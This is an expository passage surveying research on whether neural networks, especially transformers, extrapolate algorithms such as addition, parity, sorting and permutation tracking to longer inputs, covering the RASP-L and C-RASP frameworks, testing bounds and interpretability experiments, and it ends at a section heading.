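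In one experiment, networks learned to add integers from 0 to 99 and to evaluate short programs containing them. The tests used three- and four-digit integers. The NALU and three recurrent networks all solved the tasks within the training range, but only the NALU extrapolated. The networks received each integer as a single value, so they did not have to line up digits or carry. The score was the share of correct digits after rounding, which is more lenient than exact match.

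In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) questioned how reliable such results are. Earlier comparisons reported the average squared error of a single trained network, which makes it hard to tell whether the network found the right operation. Madsen and Johansen instead set a threshold for success and measured how often networks with different seeds reached it. Across 4,800 experiments, they found that consistently learning to extrapolate was difficult, especially for multiplication.

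A threshold is needed because nearly correct weights can work on small numbers but fail on larger ones. An adder with weights of 0.999 instead of 1 gets every sum of two-digit numbers right after rounding, because its error is never more than 0.2, but it gives 8,991 for 5,000 + 4,000. In multiplication, even the percentage error grows with the numbers. If both weights are 0.99, a product of 2,500 comes out about 8% too low and a product of 25 million about 16% too low, while a sum of any size is 1% too low. This may partly explain why multiplication was harder, though difficulties in training could matter as much.

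### What was left to learn

The designers of these networks and inputs had already supplied most of each solution.

| Task | Supplied by the design or the input | Left for training |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in treasure value, sorted list | The order of the values | Subtracting the first from the last |
| Shortest paths | Messages between neighbors, the minimum, the number of rounds, a marked source | Adding a distance and an edge weight |
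| Motion of stars | The gravitational term for each pair | Linear functions of the terms and velocities |
| Sums and products | The arithmetic operations | Choosing the inputs and the operation |

Wittig and colleagues proved that standard graph networks cannot compute shortest distances unless the source node is marked. Marking one node is still not enough to compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects all the nodes. When a network fails at these tasks for lack of such marks, the failure provides no evidence about whether training can find the algorithm, because no choice of parameters would have worked.

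When so little is left to learn, success is strong evidence that the network carries out the intended algorithm, and for Bellman-Ford a proof and an inspection confirm it. Success is much weaker evidence that networks discover algorithms, because someone had to know that shortest paths require a minimum before putting one in the design. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right nonlinear steps often takes expert knowledge or a search through many designs.

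Anyone who knows Bellman-Ford could program it directly, but *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (Numeroso, 2024) gives a reason to train a network instead. Classical algorithms need clean inputs, such as a graph with known weights, and converting real data into that form can lose information. A network could learn the conversion and the algorithm together.

In one of Xu and colleagues' 2019 experiments, networks played a shortest-path game in which they had to learn the cost of each move from examples. Graph networks with seven rounds, as many as the standard Bellman-Ford algorithm needs, got 95% of the answers right. Those with only four rounds got 94%. The researchers attribute this to a faster version of Bellman-Ford that also fits the network's structure. But the test games came from the training distribution, so we can't tell from the scores whether the four-round networks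 learned the faster algorithm or an approximation that works for games of that size.

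## Copying, parity and the tasks a transformer can extend

A standard transformer has no parts designed for a particular algorithm, yet it can extend some tasks to longer inputs but not others that look just as easy. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to copy strings. When all the symbols in a string were different, networks trained on up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two symbols, the networks failed at longer lengths. They also failed at parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd, doing no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training.

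Zhou and colleagues placed the training examples at random points in the network's context, which trained every position code. Untrained codes therefore do not explain the difference.

To copy a string of distinct symbols, a network only has to go back to the original string, find the symbol it just wrote, and write the one after it. In k d m t, for example, it writes m after d. These steps are the same at any length. But when symbols repeat, the last symbol written may not determine the next one. In a b b a, one b is followed by b and the other by a. The network could match the last five symbols instead, but a string of 50 a's and b's contains 46 runs of five neighboring symbols, and only 32 different runs are possible, so some must repeat. Longer strings contain longer repeats. The network could also look back by the length of the string, but that distance changes with every new length,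 as it does in addition.

### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose operations match those of a transformer. Some operations change each symbol separately. Another works like attention, letting each position collect information from the earlier positions that meet a condition. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers and simple uses of position. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but cannot halve a position or find the middle of the input.

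The conjecture concerns transformers that are already nearly perfect within the training range. Such a network is likely to extrapolate if three conditions hold:

1. A single set of transformer weights can produce the right next symbol at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes this computation.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

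Zhou and colleagues tested seven tasks.

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at 150 after training on up to 60 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% at 60 after training on up to 10 |
| Copying distinct symbols | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training on up to 40 |
| Sorting | Yes | Strong at 50 after training on up to 35 |
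| Copying strings of two symbols | None found | Fails |
| Addition | None found | No better than chance |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance |

Seven tasks are a small sample, and earlier researchers had already reported results for most of them. Better support for the conjecture comes from experiments where Zhou and colleagues used it to change how well networks extrapolated. For addition, they used the same format as Zhou, Alon and colleagues, with matching letters and the units digit first, which shortens the program. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then got 50-digit sums right, even when the carry was as long as possible. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order, which needs a longer program, failed on long carries until the training data included carries of every length equally often. For parity, the researchers labeled each bit and had the network write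 the running result after every 1. All networks trained on up to 40 bits were then perfectly accurate at 50 bits.

Another experiment kept the length fixed. The network had to decide whether 20 bits were all 1s, but in training the last five always were, so a network that ignored them would have fit the data perfectly. In the test, any 0 was among the last five, and the network still got every answer right. Searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, while leaving out the last five positions takes more. The network therefore extrapolated correctly even though its training data fit both rules. If the task had been to ignore the last five bits, the same tendency to learn the shorter program would presumably have produced the wrong rule.

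### C-RASP and an idealized learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, therefore used C-RASP, a small formal language for counting and comparing. A program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. Three lines are enough to recognize strings with more a's than b's:

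1. A(i) = the number of a's in the first i symbols
2. B(i) = the number of b's in the first i symbols
3. M(i) is true if B(i) + 1 ≤ A(i)

The program accepts a string if M is true at the last position. It accepts a b b a a:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | true | false | false | false | true |

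A transformer can compare the number of a's and b's in a string of any length, apart from limits of precision. One attention head that weights all positions equally computes the share of a's, and another computes the share of b's. Comparing the shares gives the same answer as comparing the counts.

Huang and colleagues also allowed conditions that depend on nearby symbols or on properties of a position, such as whether it is even. They proved that parity has no C-RASP program even with these additions. Comparing two counts shows which is larger, but the answer to parity changes with every additional 1. There is also no program that decides whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. A recurrent network can do this easily because it only has to remember one symbol. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes a similar contrast in looking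 up a symbol that occurs several times. A program exists if the task uses the first occurrence, but not if it uses the last.

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner extrapolates on any task that has a C-RASP program. For each n, this learner chooses a transformer that can read up to n symbols, is right on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and has nearly the lowest possible complexity penalty. The penalty increases with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends on position. For a task with a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols whenever n is above some fixed length N₀.

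This happens because the penalty for a transformer that runs the program stays below a fixed limit, however large n is. The learner never has to exceed that limit, and only finitely many algorithms fall within it. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once n/2 is large enough to include a mistake by each of them, only correct algorithms remain.

The theorem does not specify how large N₀ is. Real training uses a small sample of strings, may not find the lowest penalty, and does not use this particular penalty. The transformers in the theorem also multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts the spreading of attention that Veličković and colleagues described.

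Huang and colleagues proved that the theorem does not cover copying arbitrary strings. In any transformer that the theorem covers, the first half of an input can pass at most C × log₂ N bits to the second, where N is the length of each half and C does not depend on N. Copying an arbitrary string of N a's and b's requires N bits, so C would have to be at least 100 for N = 1,000 and about 50,000 for N = 1,000,000, and no fixed C is enough for every N. The same argument rules out addition in its plain format, but not parity, where the second half needs only one bit from the first. For parity, the proof shows that there is no C-RASP program, but it is still an open question whether the theorem covers some tasks that C-RASP cannot express.

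The experiments closely matched the theory. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50, tested them on lengths from 101 to 150, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Among 17 regular languages, they found programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. The networks extrapolated on all 13 but failed on the other four, even though the researchers had chosen training settings that did well up to length 100. Because of that choice, the successes do not show how a typical training run would perform. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), which extends the theory to networks that write out their steps, calls C-RASP a central tool for guaranteeing this kind of extrapolation.

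Transformers sometimes fail at parity because they never learned the task, even at the training lengths, rather than because they failed to extrapolate. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) reports transformers that were nearly perfect at sorting and at comparing counts up to length 150 but had low accuracy on parity even at the training lengths.

### Hundreds of generated tasks

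The RASP-L conjecture has been less accurate on tasks that nobody picked by hand. Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, generated hundreds of tasks from the shortest RASP-L programs. Contrary to the conjecture, networks trained on tasks with very short programs did not extend to longer inputs. In some cases the networks failed only because they did not stop writing, and supplying the correct length fixed the problem, as it partly had for Newman and colleagues on SCAN. Cheng concludes that the earlier claims do not hold beyond carefully handcrafted tasks.

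This conflicts with the idea that a short program is enough, but not necessarily with the full conjecture. An even shorter program may give the same answers as a generated program on short inputs, in which case the third condition fails and the conjecture does not predict extrapolation. The output format also matters. Swapping every a for b and every b for a takes one line of RASP-L if each output symbol is in the same position as its input symbol. If the network has to write the whole answer after the input, it must keep track of its place among repeated symbols and determine when to stop, so the task becomes as hard as copying with repeats.

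Failures for these reasons would be consistent with the conjecture but would make it much less useful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, so often nobody can check the third condition in advance. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) makes the more basic objection that a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together.

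Even a task that has a C-RASP program can be hard for a transformer to extend to longer strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) considers a version of parity with a bound k, which has a program. The paper's upper limit on how many training strings a network might need for this task grows exponentially with k. The limit grows only polynomially for checking that a string has more than k a's, and in experiments transformers extended tasks of this kind to longer strings much better than they extended bounded parity.

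Cheng's results do not contradict the theorem of Huang and colleagues, because the theorem assumes an idealized learner and N₀ could be far beyond the lengths used in training. They also don't challenge the other half of the pattern, which is that transformers usually fail on tasks without a program. The lack of a program therefore seems to predict failure better than having one predicts success. When a task has no program, failure is also weak evidence that training preferred a heuristic, since an ordinary transformer may have had no general solution to learn.

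### Counting the 1s

Transformers can learn parity at a fixed length. Liu, Ash and colleagues studied how in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). An automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. A parity automaton needs two states, even and odd, and changes state at every 1. It takes 100 steps to read 100 bits, while a transformer may have only a few layers. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it produces the same states as the automaton with far fewer layers than steps.

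"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with far fewer layers than there are input symbols. Each symbol gives a rule for moving between states, and two neighboring rules can be combined into one. Combining rules in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, covers 100 symbols in seven rounds, since 2⁷ = 128. For parity, one layer is enough. Its attention counts the 1s, and the rest of the layer works out whether the count is odd.

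Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. There were far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorized them.

A network that counts the 1s must still tell odd counts from even ones. In the shortcut that Liu and colleagues constructed, the network stores the answer for each possible count, so it has no reliable answer for a count that training did not cover. Among a million strings of 100 random bits, on average fewer than one has 25 or fewer 1s, or 75 or more. When the researchers changed how often 1s occurred in the test strings, an LSTM remained perfectly accurate, but the transformers' accuracy fell and was lowest on counts that had been rare in training.

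The errors fit the counting explanation, although Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few simple networks directly. Changing the share of 1s is a more specific test than making the strings longer because it requires no new positions. The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply at new lengths. Training with randomly shifted positions helped but did not fix the problem, and neither did removing the position codes. Longer strings contain larger counts, so a network with stored answers would fail on them even if its position codes worked.

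This kind of network uses a general procedure to count but a heuristic to decide whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues steered transformers toward the step-by-step method by having them write down each state and attend more to recent symbols. These networks made no errors on strings longer than those in training.

### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A network that handles several lengths may have one procedure for all of them or a separate solution for each. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, used the amount of training data that networks needed to tell these possibilities apart. If one procedure serves all lengths, examples of one length should help the network learn the others. They measured this with a sharing factor:

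(N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here N₂ is the number of examples a network needs to learn inputs of length 2 alone, N₃ is the number for length 3, and so on. N_joint is the number for learning all lengths from 2 to L together. A factor well above 1 means that the network reuses what it learns across lengths. A factor of about 1 suggests that it learns a separate solution for each length, and a factor below 1 means that learning the lengths together is harder than learning each separately.

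The main task was to add a list of numbers modulo m, keeping only the remainder after division by m. Parity is the case m = 2. Some networks were trained only on final answers. Others also learned to give the running totals, either next to each input number or in a chain of thought after the whole input. Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set that was enough to learn the task in each case. They tried up to 15 combinations of learning rate and random seed at each size and counted the task as learned if any of them succeeded. The study took more than 200,000 training runs. The table shows the number of examples needed for m = 5 and a score on inputs of length 20 after training on lengths 2 to 10 with as much data as possible. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

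| Network and training format | Length 5 alone | Length 10 alone | Lengths 2 to 10 together | Score at length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, final answers only | 2,000 | 5,900 | 707 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, totals next to the input | 95 | 70 | 107 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, totals after the input | 1,600 | 10,300 | 28,400 | about 0 |
| Transformer, final answers only | 1,100 | not learned | not learned | about 0 |
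| Transformer, totals after the input | 33 | 30 | 1,100 | about 0 |

With final answers only, the LSTM needed far fewer examples for all nine lengths together than for length 10 alone, so it must have learned much of what it needed for the long examples from the short ones. The transformer with totals after the input needed only about 30 examples for a single length but 1,100 for the nine lengths together, a sharing factor of 0.28. In the other formats, transformers had factors of about 1 or less, and the recurrent networks had factors well above 1. A second task, tracking permutations, showed the same pattern.

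Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths, while recurrent networks share one. They infer this from how much data the networks needed, not from inspecting the networks, so the evidence does not show which part of the solution is separate. To write a running total after the input, a transformer has to look back to the matching input number, which is a different distance away for each of the nine lengths. The network might therefore use the same addition step throughout but learn a separate lookup for each length. Zhou and colleagues' parity results are consistent with this explanation, since their networks extended the task when labels made the bits easy to find.

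The LSTM's results also depended on the format. Its sharing factor fell to about 1 when it had to write the totals after the whole input, even though it applies the same weights at every step. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to its limited memory, since it has to store the whole input before answering. A sharing factor measured in one format therefore may not hold for the same design in another.

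Across the study, higher factors were associated with success at twice the training length. Even when two networks are equally accurate within the training range, the amount of data each needed to reach that accuracy can indicate which one will extrapolate.

### How much testing would be enough

If an automaton's maximum number of states is known, a finite test can determine whether it is correct on inputs of every length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) state in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that if two automata have at most n states each and agree on every string of up to 2n − 2 symbols, they agree on all strings.

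For n = 2, strings of up to two symbols are enough. Parity gives these answers on the seven possible strings of bits:

| String | empty | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Any two-state automaton that gives the same answers must work as follows:

1. It rejects the empty string, so its starting state means "no." It accepts 1, so a 1 must take it to the other state, which means "yes."
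2. It rejects 0, so a 0 leaves it in the starting state.
3. It accepts 10, so a 0 leaves it in the "yes" state.
4. It rejects 11, so a 1 takes it from the "yes" state back to the start.

This determines all four possible moves, which are those of the parity automaton. A different rule, "the string contains a 1," agrees with parity on the first six strings but fails on the string 11.

The number of strings to test grows quickly with the number of states. With ten states, the test covers strings of up to 18 bits, of which there are 524,287. With 20 states, there are about 550 billion. The assumption about the number of states also rules out quus-like rules. An automaton that agrees with parity on every string of up to 100 symbols but differs on some longer string must have more than 51 states. Real networks have far too many states for this test. A single 32-bit value has more than four billion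 possible settings, so even a recurrent network that stored only one such value would need tests on strings of up to about 8.6 billion symbols.

For C-RASP, Chen and colleagues found a sufficient length for programs with one layer and for a restricted kind with two. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general. For each program size there is some sufficient length, since there are only finitely many programs of that size, but no algorithm can calculate a safe value from the size. The proof uses equations in whole numbers:

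1. A two-layer program can check whether the numbers of different symbols in a string solve an equation. For x · y = z, one solution is 2 · 3 = 6. The matching string starts with xx, followed by zzyZZY three times, which gives two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are markers that help the program check that all the blocks have the right size.
2. Several such checks can be combined, so for any polynomial equation there is a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.
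3. If a sufficient test length were computable, someone could run the program on every string up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would have to be equivalent to a program that always rejects, and the equation would have no solution.
4. This would be a general method for deciding whether such equations have solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such method exists.

The result applies to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If attention also has fixed precision, Yang and colleagues proved that a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the network. This is because a short rule can contain a large threshold. For example, the condition "at least 2²⁰ a's" gives the same answer as "reject everything" on every string with fewer than 1,048,576 symbols.

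Ordinary tests are still useful, because these results concern certainty about every possible program of a given size. A practical test only has to expose the wrong rules that training is likely to produce. Training on 50-symbol strings often produces rules that fail just beyond that length, and moderately longer strings expose them. It is unlikely to produce a rule that fails only past a million symbols. Such a rule would pass the test, but by the reasoning with two probabilities, it hardly weakens the evidence from a pass because it is so unlikely.

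Testing on long inputs can also take less work than the worst case suggests. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* shows that, for one-layer and fixed-precision C-RASP, the strings needed to distinguish programs have short compressed descriptions. For example, a million repetitions of one symbol are easy to describe and generate. A few very long, repetitive strings could therefore reveal a threshold that thousands of shorter random strings would not.

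Yang and colleagues suggest that their bounds help explain why transformers extrapolate from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but eventually get worse. They may be right, but a worst-case bound cannot identify the cause of a particular failure, and spreading attention or stored counts would also make performance decline. The bounds do show that no fixed multiple of the training length is a sufficient test for every task. A claim about all lengths has to rest on a limit on what the network can do, such as the reset before each call in the programs that Cai and colleagues verified.

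## Sorting and permutations, where equally accurate networks learn different solutions

Zhou and colleagues' transformers sorted lists longer than those in their training data, as the group's conjecture predicts. But as with addition, networks trained in the same way can differ in how far beyond the training range they succeed, and their scores aren't enough to identify what differs inside them. The October 2026 study *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* found an internal difference that testers can detect without longer lists.

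### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

In each problem, the network received 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from 1 to N, and a separator. It had to write the numbers from smallest to largest. Every step is the same kind of lookup. After writing 47, for example, the network has to find the smallest number in the list that is greater than 47. The order of the input doesn't matter, and the researchers used no position codes.

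The networks had two layers, each with one attention head and a feedforward block, although a single layer is enough to sort. The researchers trained them on the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. The networks they compared all sorted lists of 16 perfectly.

They then removed the second attention layer from each trained network and tested it again on lists of 16. In nearly every network, accuracy either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero. The researchers call a network single-stage if it still works without that layer and two-stage if it doesn't. Removing the first attention layer broke every network.

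The two-stage networks stayed almost perfect on lists up to the longest possible one, which contains every number from 1 to N, but the single-stage networks did not. The ablation on lists of 16, where the intact networks all had the same score, therefore predicted which networks would extrapolate. The sharing factor of Ebrahimi and colleagues also predicts extrapolation from behavior within the training range, but measuring it takes many training runs, while the ablation needs only one trained network.

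### Longer lists have closer neighbors

A longer list has to come from the same range, because the network has learned codes only for the numbers 1 to N. Its numbers are therefore closer together. To find the average gap, add the markers 0 and N + 1 at the two ends. The K numbers in the list divide the distance between the markers, N + 1, into K + 1 gaps. A random draw does not favor any of these gaps, so they all have the same average size:

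mean gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

The table gives values for N = 256. It also shows the share of neighboring pairs that differ by exactly 1, which is K/N, and the average number of runs of four consecutive numbers, such as 88, 89, 90, 91, in a random list.

| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Neighbors that differ by 1 | Runs of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.003 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 0.05 |
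| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 15 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 253 |

In training, about 63% of random lists of 16 contain at least one close pair, but longer runs of close values are rare. Only about one training list in 380 has a run of four, while lists of 64 average nearly one.

Crowding alone can make the single-stage networks fail. They cannot sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, even when the list is no longer than those in training. The chance of drawing 16 consecutive numbers at random is about one in 4 × 10²², so the roughly 250 million training lists almost certainly included no such run. Two-stage networks sort these runs correctly.

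The researchers also varied the training length. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the steps right on 32 consecutive numbers. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of whole lists would be sorted correctly. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64, where crowding is common, made no errors on consecutive numbers.

Like the Neural GPU's trouble with long carries, this fault rarely shows up on ordinary training examples. But a length test exposes the sorting fault easily because every sufficiently long list is crowded, whereas long carries are rare even in long random sums.

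Two-stage networks fail when the gap between one number in a list and the next larger one is too wide, a weakness that tests on longer lists don't reveal. One test used lists with an empty stretch between a number v and the next one, v + g, and scored only the step from v to v + g. Every network handled gaps up to some size and then failed abruptly. The limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists, which contain fewer wide gaps. Two-stage networks typically handled wider gaps than single-stage ones. By the strict definition, neither kind had learned a general algorithm, even though the two-stage networks passed the length test at every length up to N.

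### What each attention layer does

In a single-stage network, one attention layer does every lookup. It usually gives the most weight to the right number but also some to slightly larger ones, and the researchers suggest that the feedforward blocks then pick out the right number from this mixture. About 3.6 numbers each get more than 4% of the weight at the training length, rising to 8.7 at eight times that length, which makes the mixture harder to separate. In two-stage networks, the first attention layer concentrates on fewer numbers, about 1.5 at the training length and 3.1 at the longer length.

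The two-stage networks divide the lookups by the size of the gap. Without the second attention layer, most of them still find the next number if it is 1 higher but fail at wider gaps. A minority fail even at a gap of 1, and success can depend on the number itself. In one breakdown, accuracy at a gap of 1 was poor for small numbers and close to perfect above about 250.

To test this division of labor, the researchers overrode the attention in 23 two-stage networks, which sorted lists of 32 numbers drawn from 1 to 512. In one intervention, they forced the first layer's attention onto a number they chose but kept the input to the second attention layer unchanged. In the other, they forced the second layer's attention onto the chosen number. After each intervention, they counted how often the network output that number.

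When the correct next number was only 1 higher, redirecting the attention of either layer changed the answer some of the time, at rates that varied between networks. In about 20% of cases, either intervention alone was enough. When the correct number was 20 higher, redirecting the first layer almost never changed the answer, while redirecting the second nearly always did. These interventions are better evidence than a picture of the attention weights, because a layer can attend to the right number without influencing the answer.

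At medium gaps, the first layer seems to help the second by giving it an upper limit. Suppose the network has just written 250. The researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number x, then checked which number received the most attention in the second layer. That number was usually between 250 and x, and it rose with x until it leveled off at about 300. The second layer can therefore consider only numbers slightly above 250 instead of ranking the whole list. At average gaps, it attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer.

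### How the starting weights select a solution

When the random starting weights in both layers had a typical size of 0.01 and the numbers ranged from 1 to 128, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising that size to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 networks two-stage, and raising it to 0.012 in the first layer instead made none of them two-stage. The researchers attribute this to larger starting weights producing larger training updates, so that the layer with larger weights learns first. If the first layer solves the task early, training is unlikely to change the second much.

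The steered networks mostly extrapolated as expected for their type. But when the push toward the second layer was strong, some of the resulting two-stage networks relied on that layer too much, divided the work less clearly and did worse on longer lists.

The task and the network's size also affected which solution a network learned. Nearly all networks were single-stage when N was 64, and most were two-stage when N was 512. Wider networks, which store more values for each number, were more likely to learn the single-stage solution. The researchers suggest that networks learn to use the second layer when one layer can't easily tell the numbers apart.

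All two-stage networks trained on lists of 16 or more numbers sorted the longest lists essentially perfectly, but none trained on shorter lists did. How far they extrapolated to longer lists varied most at a training length of 4. Networks whose first layer paid more attention to the input at a gap of 1 were more accurate on lists of 256 (correlation 0.77).

When each layer had two attention heads, the ablation no longer predicted which networks would extend to long lists, because all of them did, including those that didn't need their second layer. One-layer networks with two heads also extended to long lists, while those with one head failed. Using a second layer is therefore only one way to handle crowded lists.

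Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. In a one-layer sorting network, they found heads that had divided the range of numbers between them. If the two-head networks did the same, each head would have fewer numbers to rank, much as the upper limit narrows the search in a two-stage network.

### Finding the smallest number

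Finding the minimum is the first step of sorting, and one attention layer is again enough to do it. The researchers trained the same design on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time allowing duplicates. Again, only some networks used the second attention layer, but now those that didn't use it did better on longer lists.

The two solutions fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks have trouble when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which becomes common as lists get longer. Single-stage networks cope better with this crowding but worse with duplicates. The researchers suggest that duplicates make it harder to focus attention. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has a score of a₂. The minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

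e^(a₁) > n × e^(a₂), or a₁ − a₂ > ln n

With one copy, any lead is enough, but the minimum has to lead by more than 2.3 with ten copies and by more than 4.6 with a hundred.

In a third task, the network had to pay out an amount by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fit. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to extrapolate better, but the networks varied continuously, with no clear split into groups.

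These results count against the idea that simpler solutions extrapolate better, at least if simpler means using fewer layers. Urdshals and Urdshals found that their networks settled into simple arrangements of heads even without a penalty on large weights, which they take as support for the view that networks naturally tend toward simple solutions. That tendency can produce a sorter that fails on longer lists. Extrapolation depends on whether the inputs that a solution handles badly become more common as the lists grow.

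The RASP-L conjecture measures simplicity by the length of a program, not by the number of layers, so the sorting results don't directly refute it. But they do show that it predicts little about a single run. Sorting has a short program, but with equal starting scales about three-quarters of the networks learned a solution that did not extend beyond the training range.

### Two ways to combine permutations

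Permutations are a second case in which equally trained networks learned different methods. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, such as three cups. Swapping the first two cups turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Together, these swaps move the first cup to the end. Anyone can work out this combined rule without knowing the cups' starting order.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to read up to 100 permutations and give the arrangement after each one. They used three objects, which have 6 possible arrangements, and five objects, which have 120. In most experiments they started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model.

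One method is to update the arrangement after every permutation, but a transformer would need a layer for each step. The associative algorithm needs far fewer, because it combines neighboring permutations in pairs, as in the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues described. At the last of eight permutations, the stored rule grows like this:

| After layer | Permutations combined at the last position |
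|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 |

Each layer doubles the number of permutations covered.

The parity-associative algorithm instead starts by computing parity, which is whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Moving the first of three cups to the end takes two swaps, so its parity is even. The parity of a whole sequence depends only on how many odd permutations it contains. The network can count these in a few layers and rule out half of the possible arrangements, leaving 3 of 6 for three cups or 60 of 120 for five. It then finds the correct one by combining the remaining information in pairs.

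### Telling the two methods apart

Li and colleagues worked out what each method should look like under probing and activation patching. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict some quantity from the values stored at one layer. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer, though the network may not use it. In activation patching, researchers replace some stored values with values from a run on a different input. If the network's answer changes, it uses those values.

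For patching, they copied a sequence and changed the first permutation in the copy. They ran the network on the copy but, at one layer, replaced the values at the first t positions with those computed for the original sequence. They then measured how far this moved the answer back toward the original one.

| Measurement | Associative algorithm | Parity-associative algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the arrangement | Works for sequences about twice as long at each further layer | Same |
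| Probe for parity | Works no earlier than the probe for the arrangement, and may never work | Works at all lengths after a few layers |
| Patching when the copy has the same final parity | Needs about twice as many restored positions at each further layer | Same |
| Patching when the copy has the opposite final parity | Same as above | After the early layers, restores the rest of the answer but leaves its parity wrong |

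The last row shows why patching can distinguish the two methods. If the network has already calculated the altered copy's parity and stored it at the last position, restoring earlier positions won't correct it.

The trained models fell into two groups that matched these predictions, and probing and patching always assigned a given model to the same group. Models in the parity-associative group had early attention heads that concentrated on odd permutations, while models in the other group had none. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model updated the arrangement step by step.

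They caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be using the proposed method. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the same point about matching any proposed algorithm to a network. They developed a way to test whether two networks use the same method without having to describe that method. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its answers, then check whether the stored values in one network's variants are more similar to those in that network than to those in the other.

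They tried it on 600 transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six methods sorted the list first, and the other two looked for duplicates by counting. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. This kind of comparison could check whether models with the same pattern under patching use the same method.

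### Accuracy on long sequences and steering

Both groups of permutation models were accurate up to a certain length, generally close to the training length, and then quickly got worse. Models with the associative pattern usually stayed accurate to greater lengths, and their accuracy on parity and on the full arrangement fell below 98% at the same length. Models in the parity-associative group stayed accurate on parity to greater lengths than on the arrangement, so some of their wrong answers still had the right parity.

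Li and colleagues trained five models in stages, on sequences of 10, 25, 50 and 100 permutations. All five, two associative and three parity-associative, mastered sequences of 25, but only the associative models extended to 50 in the next stage.

Two models could end up in different groups even if only the order of their training data differed. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while pretrained Pythia models tended toward the associative pattern and Pythia models trained from scratch toward the parity-associative one. Model size made little difference.

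Li and colleagues influenced which method a model learned by first training it on another task. Models that first learned to predict only the parity of a sequence then learned the parity-associative method. This included pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative method. Untrained models always learned the associative method if they were first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where certain permutations tended to occur together. Documents made of random permutations had no such effect, so the extra training alone was not the cause.

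### Heuristics or imprecise algorithms

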